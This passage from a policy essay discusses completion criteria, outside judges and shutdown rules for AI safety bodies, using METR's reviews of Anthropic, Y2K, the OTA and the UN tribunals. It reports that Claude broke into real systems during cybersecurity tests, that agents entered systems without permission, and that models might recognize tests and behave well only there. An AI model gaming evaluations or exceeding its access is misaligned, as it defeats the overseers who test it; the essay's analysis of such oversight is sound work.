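| Clear a known backlog, such as retesting forty released models | A fixed date, with an earlier one for accepting new cases | The duty ends and a named successor takes the rest |
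| Test new models before release | A dated review, or a regulator that has begun testing models itself | The duty continues for one year |
| Watch a danger that people can measure, such as agents' violations | A threshold met in two consecutive years, which starts a review | The duty continues |
| Supervise a research fund | Money left falls below a set sum, with at least a year's notice | The duty ends |
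| Use an emergency power to restrict a model | A date a few weeks away | The restriction ends unless officials make a new finding |
| Try out a new function whose value is uncertain | A date, with the evaluation designed at the start | The duty ends |

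## Who judges success, and who may change the criterion

A review date or a threshold can force a decision, but someone still has to judge whether the institution met its criterion. Almost everyone who knows enough to judge this stands to gain from a particular answer.

### What each party gains from the answer

The staff of a safety institute keep their jobs and budget as long as its mandate is judged unfinished, so the institute may be too slow to say that a danger has passed. It may also be too quick to praise its own work, because a good evaluation helps it win more money.

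A regulated company benefits when a safety institution declares its mandate complete, because testing stops and the company's models reach customers sooner. A reassuring verdict can also help the company raise money. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in the same autumn that METR reviewed Anthropic's safety claims.

A minister who funds a safety institute may want its job declared finished to save money, or may want to keep it open for fear of being blamed for the next accident. Private donors can have an interest in both outcomes at once. Gyges (2026) writes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR received $10 million from a RAND programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving also funds much work on AI risk, so it isn't obvious which verdict its donors would prefer.

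These interests affect how strongly each party's answer counts as evidence. Outsiders have more reason to believe an institute that announces its work is finished, or a company that admits its model is dangerous, because each is speaking against its own interest.

### Four possible judges

The people who know most about an institute's work tend to be the least independent of it.

| Judge | Knowledge | Access | Independence |
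|---|---|---|---|
| The institute itself | The best available | Everything it holds | Very low when its survival is at stake |
| Its funder | Usually limited on technical matters | Whatever it makes a condition of the money | Low, and the bias could run either way |
| An outside commission | Good, if it can recruit specialists | Only what a law or agreement gives it | Good, if members have fixed terms and no stake in the result |
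| A legislature's auditor | Strong on money and records, weaker on AI | A legal right to government records, but seldom to a company's | The highest of the four |

Britain's National Audit Office is an example of the last kind of judge. Its head serves a single ten-year term, ministers can't dismiss him, and he has a legal right to see departments' documents. But he can't legally question the merits of the government's policy objectives, so he could report whether AISI had met a written criterion but not whether ministers had chosen a good one. He would have much less to audit if there were no written criterion.

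An outside commission has trouble finding independent members because most people who can judge an AI evaluation have worked for a developer, an evaluator or one of the few donors who fund the field. The smallpox campaign dealt with a similar problem by recruiting sceptics from countries that would suffer if its commission was wrong. An AI commission could include someone from a bank or hospital that relies on the models, and someone from another country's institute.

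No single judge does well on all three counts, so dividing the work makes sense. The institute can supply the evidence, a commission can decide whether the criterion is met, and an auditor can check that the commission saw the full record. The funder then decides what to do, much as Texas legislators vote only after the sunset staff have published their findings.

### A correct verdict from a weak method

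METR's 2026 work on Anthropic is a good example of an outside judge examining a company's safety claim. In August, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight numbered claims and depends heavily on three of them. Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave.

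The claim about unnoticed misalignment rests on four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones. Anthropic said two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and two make it "somewhat unlikely", and concluded that it was "very unlikely". Combining modest evidence this way is reasonable if errors in the four lines are independent, but several could be wrong for the same reason if a model could recognize tests and behave well in them.

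Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

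METR and Anthropic therefore agreed on the answer but disagreed about whether Anthropic had shown it. This disagreement matters because a method that would produce the answer "low" regardless of the truth provides almost no evidence, even when that answer is correct.

A little arithmetic shows how much is lost. Suppose that before any assessment, an observer thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is low. A company's method reports "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 80% of the time when it is high. After a report of "low", the chance that the risk really is low is

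(0.9 × 0.95) ÷ (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 91%

The report has raised the observer's estimate of the chance that the risk is low by about one percentage point. If the method reported "low" only 5% of the time when the risk was high, the same report would raise that chance to about 99.4%. The verdict is the same and probably correct in both cases, but only the more sensitive method gives the observer much reason to relax.

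This is why a criterion should require a company to *show* that the risk is low, using a method tested on cases where the risk was in fact high. METR's agreement doesn't meet that standard. If the models are safe mainly because they can't do much harm, the reason for confidence also weakens with each more capable model, and the company then has to rely on the alignment methods and safeguards that METR doubted.

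METR had reached a similar verdict in May on a different part of Anthropic's previous risk report. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low, based partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) found that the survey was small and its questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do the work.

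Anthropic's search for security incidents is a more concrete example of an insensitive method. In July the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering files for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Preparing for an outside judge exposed a gap in the company's search before METR had judged anything.

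### What evaluators could see and publish in autumn 2026

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but did not, and it made no redactions. Still, readers can't tell how cautious reviewers become when a company could suppress everything they write, and the public might never have learned of a vetoed review.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic gave six METR staff such access in October. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team. Anthropic also provides equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR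 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other research organizations, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers all four good choices but points out that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

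| Work | What evaluators could see | What the company could do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim | The internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part |
| METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up | Internal data, and about fifteen interviews with staff | Redact non-public information |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Nearly everything the company's risk team can see | Require narrow redactions, but not veto the report |
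| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Anthropic gives its other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need independence, which includes holding no shares in the developer. METR takes donations and no company money, but it accepts free tokens, which are credits for using a company's models. Gyges objects that these are worth a lot of money. They are less of a temptation than a salary, but some of METR's research would be harder without them.

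#### What redactions can hide

METR's study of research speed shows how much a right to redact can matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the study. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

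METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR publish this conclusion but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible safety concern but also a commercial one, and outsiders can't separate the two. METR had the right to say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least knew how much they were taking on trust.

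The company also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. A check like that could have settled the argument over whether OpenAI's Superalignment team got the 20% of computing power it was promised.

Even so, the public learned something through this access that it would not otherwise have known. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it thought that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but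 thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR published two reviews in three weeks that must have been unwelcome at Anthropic, which counts against Gyges's conclusion that METR can't be a meaningful check on the company. His other points are harder to answer. METR has only about 35 employees, some of them have close friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't end its own supervision. METR itself noted that it might lose access in future if it criticizes redactions. It can inform the public about Anthropic, but it can't make the company do anything.

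OpenAI's right to ask for a delay could matter as much as redaction. Developers now release new models every few weeks, so a finding published two months late may concern a model that millions of people already use. An agreement should cap the delay and let the evaluator say immediately that a report exists.

Better access also won't help much if nobody has written down what the evaluator is supposed to judge, because the evaluator will then have to rely on personal opinion. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

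### How Anthropic revised its own policy

Anthropic has tried to write such criteria since September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It required stronger safeguards for more capable models, and the company promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. The company also promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained a model that reached ASL-3.

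In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the policy, dropping the promise about ASL-4 and allowing six months between full rounds of testing instead of three. It explained, plausibly, that testing every three months had forced staff to rush evaluations when they could have been improving them. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety policies, objected that the new version replaced precise thresholds with vaguer descriptions.

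A smaller change in May 2025 looks worse because of its timing. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which was meant to prevent model theft, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that handle the model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, criticized the company for weakening the requirement just before having to meet it. Excluding such insiders may have been realistic, since few companies can stop a determined employee who has access. But Anthropic could have said so in 2023, when none of its models had to meet the standard.

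The largest change came in February 2026, when version 3 removed the unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It replaced the old promise with a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders would review.

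Chris Painter, METR's policy director, worried that without firm thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. The advocate Nathan Calvin later listed the change among his reasons to doubt Anthropic, in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. Calvin also complained that the company had written a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that Anthropic raises standards across the industry only if it stays among the leaders, and he listed sacrifices it had made for safety, including strict filters against help with biological weapons.

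Anthropic's conduct since then partly supports both sides. Cotra notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some training in 2026 after their models misbehaved, so a company can slow down without having promised to. But outsiders could not have predicted when either company would slow down, or said what would have obliged it to.

Anthropic's August risk report both lists further revisions to the policy and gives the company's verdict on its models. The revisions include new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and changes to the rules on redaction and review. The risk reports began as voluntary practice for future obligations under the policy. The pilot, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), appeared in October 2025, and METR also reviewed it. Some of Anthropic's revisions have therefore made its claims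 easier to examine, even as the company has promised less about what it would do if those claims were false.

### Rules for changing a criterion

Anthropic found some of its first promises hard to keep and learned from others, so a ban on revising the criterion would be foolish. But Anthropic also had to meet the criterion it was rewriting, and it sometimes made changes shortly before a test. Four rules would make such changes visible while still allowing them.

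**A change should apply only to assessments that start after its publication.** Under this rule, Anthropic would have scored Claude Opus 4 against the wider security standard. It could still have released the model, but it would have had to say so if its security fell short. Developers can learn of new dangers within days, and an institute or company could still take stricter precautions at once, because the rule governs only how an assessment is scored. If a requirement turns out to be useless or harmful, the people in charge can waive it, provided they record it as "waived" and not as "met".

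**Whoever makes the change should publish the reasons.** They should say whether the old criterion measured the wrong thing or had become too burdensome to meet. Anthropic's argument for less frequent testing was about measurement, while its argument for dropping the pause was about competitors. The second argument might justify the decision, but it doesn't show that the old threshold was set at the wrong level. Publishing reasons takes little time, so speed is a poor excuse for omitting them. The need for secrecy is a better excuse, but sensitive details can be shared privately with the judge.

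California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to justify any material change within 30 days. But Anthropic wrote a second, weaker framework to comply with the law, so it probably doesn't have to justify changes to its main policy under SB 53.

**When a criterion changes, the judge should keep scoring the old one for at least two more rounds.** Suppose a company has promised to act once AI doubles the speed of its research, and then raises the threshold to a tripling. If the measured speed-up is about two, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, the company would go from a borderline result to a probable pass. Showing both scores side by side would make it obvious that the result improved because of the new threshold and not because of any change in the company's models.

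Scoring the old criterion takes staff away from newer dangers, but only for two rounds. If the old criterion has become meaningless, the judge can add a note explaining why. METR did something similar in May, when Anthropic planned to amend its risk report in response to criticism. METR published its review of the original alongside its review of the expected changes, and told readers to start with the original.

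**Graders should re-rate a fixed set of past cases under the original definition.** The dot experiments are one reason for this check. It can also separate a change in the graders from a change in the rules. Suppose an institute keeps 200 transcripts from its first year, when graders failed 40 of them. In 2028, new graders fail 52 under the original definition and 90 under the current one. Stricter grading accounts for 12 of the 50 extra failures, and the new definition accounts for the other 38. If the institute reported a surge in dangerous behaviour that year, readers could see how much of it to discount.

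The weakness of this rule is that old transcripts contain only old kinds of failure. An archive from 2026 would be of little help in judging an attack that nobody had imagined by then. The institute can add new cases every year as long as it never removes the original ones. The original cases keep the old scale fixed, and the new ones cover what the field has learned since.

These rules work best when the organization that must meet a criterion can't approve changes to it alone. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy have proposed changes, and the board has approved them after consulting a trust that appoints some of the board's members. That is more than many companies do, but everyone involved has a duty to the company. An institute could propose its own changes and leave approval to the commission that judges it. The commission could have a deadline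 of perhaps 30 days, so that a slow decision can't block an urgent revision.

A company that adopts the rules voluntarily can repeal them by a vote of its board. A funder can make them a condition of a grant, and a legislature can put them in the statute that creates an institute, where the institute's director cannot change them.

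## The cost of closing a safety body too early

Even careful people using a good criterion can close a safety body too early, because when nothing goes wrong for several years, the body may have prevented the harm or the danger may never have been serious. The people who fixed the year 2000 computer problem (Y2K) and their critics have argued for 25 years about which explanation is right in that case.

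### The year 2000 problem

Programmers in the 1960s saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits, and many later programmers did the same. A computer might therefore read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate ages, expiry dates and interest, or shut down. Governments worried most that unrelated systems worldwide would fail on the same night.

Nobody knows exactly what the repairs cost. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists estimates for the United States from about $100 billion to $225 billion. One research firm estimated the worldwide cost at $320 billion, and a Newsweek journalist estimated it at $500 billion.

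Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some American Medicare payments were late, and some card companies charged customers twice. One of the worst failures came to light only later. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes how a computer system in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's dates of birth. More than 150 pregnant women got wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and women at high risk were told they needed no further testing.

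John Koskinen, who led the White House's work on Y2K, got little thanks when the date change passed calmly. He told American RadioWorks' *Separating Hype from Reality* that he could have been a hero only if half the world had stopped and someone had then restarted it.

#### Countries that prepared less

Critics of the Y2K effort pointed to countries that had prepared less without having more problems. Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, notes that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and that Eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet neither had serious failures. He argues that most of the money was wasted, and that most organizations should have waited and fixed whatever broke.

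Quiggin also thinks the evidence was clear by mid-1999. The consulting firm Gartner expected 35% of failures in 1999, because many financial systems process dates in advance, and 65% in 2000. No critical system had failed in 1999, so he expected none in 2000. But by the rule of three, a year with no failures is compatible with an expected number as high as three, which on Gartner's split would imply five or six in 2000. Many companies had also aimed to finish their repairs by December 1998, which partly explains why no critical system failed in 1999.

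Italy is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it still spent about half as much as the United States in 1999 (about $97 per telephone line against $195, in figures that Thomas reproduces). Late starters also got more for their money. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national programmes with United Nations backing, found that the cost of repairing a line of code had fallen from at least a dollar in 1996 to a few cents. By then the early starters had also worked out which equipment was at risk. Bulgaria is harder to explain this way, since it spent $2 by the same kind of measure while Sweden spent $318.

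The best evidence that Y2K repairs mattered comes from tests run before 2000. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear operator set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Britain's defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. But experts had greatly overestimated one of the most feared problems. They had expected 2–3% of the chips built into machinery to fail, and late in 1999 analysts put the rate at 0.001%.

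Repairs to critical systems are therefore probably much of the reason so little went wrong, while much of the other work could have waited until something broke. Nobody measured how much money went to each. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its government accounted for the programme in a 17-page report. Most of those who judged the effort afterwards had already taken sides. Thomas had led Deloitte's Y2K consulting, the Senate committee had spent two years urging people to prepare, and Quiggin had predicted in print that the bug might never cause serious problems. In a later essay, *Y2K*, Quiggin observes that after 25 years hardly anyone has changed their mind.

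#### Closing on time

The bodies that coordinated the Y2K work closed quickly. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, as its charter required, and the international centre was due to close the next day. The White House council stayed open until the end of March to monitor for problems on the leap day, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000).

All three could have found reasons to carry on. Gartner expected Y2K faults to peak in the middle of 2000, and the Senate committee named protecting vital computer systems from attack as the next big challenge but left that work to others. These closures still look right, because the date had passed and the remaining faults were small. An AI institute will find it harder to know when to stop, since a dangerous model could arrive in any year.

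### How Congress lost its technology office

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on the possible benefits and harms of new technologies. Like AISI, OTA was a small group of specialists advising politicians, though it was not a safety body. In its last year it had about 200 staff and a budget of about $22 million, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2007). In 1995 a new congressional majority that wanted smaller government stopped its funding.

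The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* sets out the reasons members of Congress gave for closing OTA. The main one was duplication. Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee in charge of the budget, admitted that OTA had done a good job but said other agencies could do the same work. Critics also complained that OTA's reports took 18 months or more and often arrived after Congress had decided. Some Republicans thought OTA was biased, especially after it criticized Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defence.

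Packard's case depended on other agencies giving Congress technical advice, since he did not argue that Congress no longer needed it. They were slow to provide it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) published its first technology assessment in November 2002, seven years after OTA lost its funding, and had published 16 by April 2020. OTA had produced about 750 publications in 23 years, although that total includes background papers and GAO's doesn't. GAO had no dedicated office for the work until 2019.

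The Research Service was also expected to take over OTA's work. In 1999 it spread its science analysts among its other units, which its managers saw as an improvement. Peter Blair, who wrote a book about OTA, thought the change had diluted the Service's expertise, and that the Service could never have replaced OTA anyway.

In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration reviewed the advice available to Congress. It found that Congress needed more technical expertise but that nearly every measure of its capacity was getting worse. Committee staff, for instance, fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015. That decline had other causes, so it doesn't show the effect of closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The academy recommended strengthening the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Congressional Research Service and adding a small office for a science adviser. It did not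 assess whether to revive OTA, because Congress had already spent years building up GAO instead.

Duffany (2025), in *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, quotes a letter from 34 House members, who wrote that one OTA study of the Social Security Administration's computers had saved more than $350 million. That would have funded OTA at its final budget for about 16 years. But OTA's advocates chose this example, and nobody seems to have worked out which mistakes Congress made after 1995 because it lacked such a study.

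Attempts to revive the office have failed so far. The House voted $6 million for it in the 2020 budget, but the final law left the money out. The 34 members asked for the same sum in May 2025, and Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported that their leader, Mark Takano, planned to reintroduce legislation.

The replacement, GAO's technology office, isn't secure either. In June 2025 a House committee approved a 49% cut to GAO, and GAO officials warned that its technology assessments might end. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill, would establish the office in law, give it $13.4 million a year and require reauthorization after ten years. A year before that deadline, the head of GAO and the office's director would each report on whether the office was still necessary. The review is a good requirement, but the bill assigns it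 to the two officials least likely to conclude that the office is no longer needed.

Packard's argument would have been much stronger if Congress had built up GAO's office before closing OTA. Closing OTA before anyone was ready to replace it saved $22 million a year, but for years it left Congress without its main source of advice on technology.

### A break-even calculation

Ministers who are thinking of closing an institute can compare the money they would save with the harm they would risk. All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the institute costs £60 million a year, and closing it would raise the yearly chance of a £10 billion harm. Keeping it pays when

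rise in yearly chance × £10 billion > £60 million

The break-even rise is therefore £60 million ÷ £10 billion, or 0.6 percentage points. If the harm were only £1 billion, the rise would have to exceed 6 percentage points.

The rise in risk from closing an institute depends on how much the institute achieves as well as on how dangerous AI is. If the yearly chance of a harm would be 2% without the institute, the institute has to cut that chance by 30%, to 1.4%, to be worth its budget. An institute whose advice developers ignored would fail this test however great the danger.

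#### Adding the cost of rebuilding

The calculation assumes that the institute stays closed. Suppose instead that ministers see their mistake after two years and reopen it. They resume paying the normal budget, plus £90 million to recruit staff and replace equipment, and the institute takes two more years to become effective. A delay like this is plausible because specialists find other work quickly, as Jan Leike did when OpenAI dissolved Superalignment.

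Ministers would save £120 million over the two closed years and then spend £90 million on rebuilding, a net saving of £30 million. The country would face the extra risk for four years. The break-even rise is now 30 ÷ (4 × 10,000), or 0.075 percentage points, an eighth of the original figure.

| Years closed before rebuilding starts | Net saving | Years of extra risk | Break-even rise in yearly chance |
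|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £30 million | 4 | 0.075 points |
| 5 | £210 million | 7 | 0.3 points |
| 10 | £510 million | 12 | 0.425 points |
| Never rebuilt | £60 million a year | Every year | 0.6 points |

Short closures are the worst value because they save the least money to offset the cost of rebuilding. A two-year closure would lose money if rebuilding cost more than £120 million, even if the closure added no risk.

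The table covers only the case in which ministers want the institute back. If nobody needs it any more, closing it saves £600 million over ten years. If it is still needed and closing it would add one percentage point of risk a year, four years of that risk have an expected cost of £400 million, or £370 million after subtracting the £30 million net saving. Closing then has the lower expected cost unless the chance that the institute is still needed exceeds 600 ÷ 970, or about 62%. If closing would add five points of risk a year, that threshold falls to about 23%.

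Both cut-offs assume that ministers notice their mistake within two years. If nobody is watching for signs of it, ministers may not notice it until the disaster happens.

### When any disaster will do

A director could abuse this calculation by naming a large enough disaster. If the harm might be £1 trillion, the break-even rise falls to 0.006 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, so even an institute that did nothing useful could claim to pass. *A precautionary tale* (2002) observes that the most common defence of the Y2K spending was that it was worthwhile "just to be on the safe side", which no result could have refuted.

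The estimate should therefore rest on evidence that outsiders can check. Y2K planners relied for too long on a guess about chips that testing later showed was thousands of times too high. The institute can start with the recorded cost of real events, such as past cyberattacks, to estimate the size of the harm, and then separately justify any claim that AI would make them worse. To estimate the likelihood, it can count near misses, such as agents breaking into systems they had no permission to enter.

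The institute's own contribution is the hardest part to estimate. It can keep a dated record of the serious faults it found that the developer had missed and then fixed. It can also compare models it tested with models it didn't, much as Quiggin compared Australia with Italy. The models that developers withheld from AISI in September 2026 might allow a small comparison of this kind, although US agencies were reviewing them. Reviewers would also have to ask who else would have found the faults, which was Packard's question about OTA.

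These comparisons need good records, and companies have little reason to disclose their failures voluntarily. After the Y2K rollover, 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had reported some. An institute that relies on developers to report near misses could be misled in the same way.

A scheduled review makes exaggeration harder because the institute has to state its forecast before the next few years' evidence arrives. Suppose it puts the yearly chance of serious harm at 2% and says this implies about 20 observed near misses before the next review. If observers see two, it should lower its estimate or explain why near misses were a poor guide. If it has raised its estimate of the size of the possible harm tenfold, it should be able to point to something new. A fixed date also stops the institute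 from asking for renewal just after a frightening incident, and ministers from closing it just after a quiet spell. The review still can't confirm a forecast about a catastrophe that has never happened, so much depends on how closely near misses track the risk of serious harm.

Reviewers may lean towards caution themselves. Quiggin points out that anyone who argued for fewer Y2K repairs risked blame if a system failed, while nobody got into trouble for spending too much. He suggests giving someone the official job of disagreeing, as the Catholic Church once did with the "devil's advocate" who argued against declaring someone a saint. In a review of an AI institute, that person would make the best case for closing it, and the institute's staff can be relied on to argue for keeping it open.

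### Making a wrong closure easier to reverse

Ministers can take more risk in closing a body if they can reopen it quickly. One way to make this possible is to leave the body dormant, with its legal powers but no staff or budget. The US Office of Technology Assessment has been dormant since the 1990s, because Congress stopped funding it but never repealed its statute. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could probably restart it just by funding it again. It would still need a new board, director, staff and premises.

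Dormancy has allowed at least one agency to be revived. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies how federal agencies can improve their procedures, lost its funding in 1995, as did the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress revived the Conference in 2009 with $1.5 million, 14 years later, but OTA is still unfunded. Revival has been slow because neither agency had a restart condition, so supporters had to win a budget vote.

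A restart condition would specify in advance which events would require the institute to reopen. For example, ministers might have to reopen it within 60 days if developers reported two serious losses of control in a year, or if the regulator that took over its testing fell six months behind. The law would have to name someone to watch for these events and set aside money for reopening. Otherwise the restart could be held up by the kind of budget fight that let the American cyber act lapse twice.

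Staged cuts are another way to limit the damage. In 1995 Representative Amo Houghton proposed moving OTA's work into the Research Service, cutting 50 of its 190 jobs and reducing its budget from $22 million to $15 million. The plan would have kept most of the analysts, but the final law did not include it. An AI institute could shrink by a quarter each year and pause the cuts if serious faults in released models increased. The main drawback is that the best staff may leave after the first cut. Trimming every team equally could also leave none of them able to run a full test, so it would be better to close whole functions, starting with those that other organizations already perform.

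The third option is to keep a small reserve team. Suppose it costs £6 million a year, reduces the rebuilding time from two years to six months and cuts the extra cost of rebuilding from £90 million to £30 million. A two-year closure would then save £78 million and leave two and a half years of extra risk. The break-even rise goes up from 0.075 to about 0.31 percentage points, so ministers could accept about four times as much added risk before the expected losses from closure exceeded the savings. If they never needed the institute again, they would have spent £60 million on the reserve over ten years.

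Some members of the reserve could have other jobs. The White House's Y2K command centre had an estimated 175 to 200 people, including officials from many agencies and outside contractors. An AI reserve could draw on regulators and universities, but its members would need to practise on current models several times a year. Someone who had last tested a model 18 months earlier would have to relearn much of the job during the emergency.

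## Closing down: remaining duties, records and staff

Even a body that closes at the right time leaves work behind. The United Nations has dealt with this problem for more than twenty years at two courts, which tried people for crimes committed in the wars in the former Yugoslavia and the genocide in Rwanda.

### Two tribunals and their target dates

The UN Security Council created the Yugoslav tribunal in 1993 and the Rwandan one in 1994. In August 2003 it endorsed a "completion strategy" under which the tribunals were to finish investigations by the end of 2004, trials by the end of 2008 and all other work, mainly appeals, in 2010. To save time, prosecutors would concentrate on the most senior suspects and judges would send lesser cases to national courts.

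The prosecutors largely met the first date, the only one that depended mostly on their own work. The Rwandan tribunal issued its last trial judgment in 2012 and closed in December 2015. The Yugoslav tribunal issued its last trial judgment in November 2017 and closed a month later, seven years behind schedule.

The delay was partly due to suspects who were still free. Neither tribunal had a police force, so both had to wait for governments to make arrests. Serbia arrested Ratko Mladić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb army, in May 2011, after the year the Yugoslavia tribunal was supposed to finish. If the Council had closed that tribunal on time and put nothing in its place, Mladić would have escaped trial there by hiding until it closed.

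The Council removed that incentive in December 2010 by creating the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (the Mechanism). It opened in Tanzania in 2012 and in The Hague in 2013, and overlapped with the tribunals for several years. It took over the remaining fugitives' cases, appeals, witness protection, supervision of prison sentences and the archives. By 2024, all 253 people the tribunals had indicted were accounted for, according to *UN war crimes tribunals move closer to completion* (Global Issues, 2024).

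An AI company under investigation could also try to delay the case until the evaluator closes. The evaluator's open cases should therefore pass to a successor with at least the same powers, and the company should know this from the start.

### A temporary body after fourteen years

The Council wanted the Mechanism to be "small, temporary and efficient", and to shrink over time. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains how the Council checks this. The Council gave the Mechanism four years at first, then two-year periods "unless the Council decides otherwise". Before each new period, the Mechanism reports on its progress, a working group of Council members examines the report, and the Council normally passes a resolution.

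The Mechanism's last trial for genocide or war crimes ended in May 2026, when the defendant, Félicien Kabuga, died. *Letter dated 18 May 2026 from the President* (Gatti Santana, 2026) reports that the Mechanism still had 199 staff and a budget of $56.1 million for the year. The table shows its main remaining duties.

| Residual duty | Position in 2026 | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervise prison sentences | Eight countries enforce sentences, but two convicts were still in UN cells because no country had taken them | The last sentence ends, or another body takes over |
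| Protect witnesses | Staff carried out 22 court orders, covering 24 witnesses, in six months | Judges lift the orders, or another body takes over |
| Help national prosecutors | Countries still ask for evidence from the tribunals' files | Countries stop prosecuting, or another body answers them |
| Keep the archives | About 4,700 metres of shelved records and 3 petabytes of digital ones | Nothing, but archivists could do it without a court |

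Looking after the archives is a residual duty that can last decades. Staff had loaded 412 terabytes, or 24.3% of the digital archive, into long-term digital storage, including about 12 terabytes in the previous six months. At that pace, loading the rest would take roughly fifty years. Staff also need to check much of the material before releasing it. They have digitized nearly all the Yugoslav tribunal's recordings, for example, but still have to check 81% of those and remove confidential passages.

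A residual body can become permanent if it holds one duty that never ends and nobody separates that duty from the others. In February 2026, the UN's internal auditors found the Mechanism's work relevant and adequately done, but warned that without a clear plan for finishing, it risked continuing "beyond what is justified". The Council had been asking for clear completion timelines since at least 2022.

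The Mechanism has not acted much like an institution trying to prolong its existence, though. Its staff had fallen by about 70% and its budget by about 50% over six years, according to the United Nations summary of a Council debate in December 2025. In May 2026 it proposed handing over or finishing its most expensive duties and cutting its staff by another 87–89% by July 2028. If it still has 199 people at the end of 2026, that would leave between 22 and 26. The prosecutor does want to keep one duty. In a speech to the Council (IRMCT, 2026), he argued that the Mechanism should remain ultimately responsible for the prisoners because they were in prison on its authority. This would preserve part of his institution, but the argument is also reasonable.

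#### The deadlock of 2026

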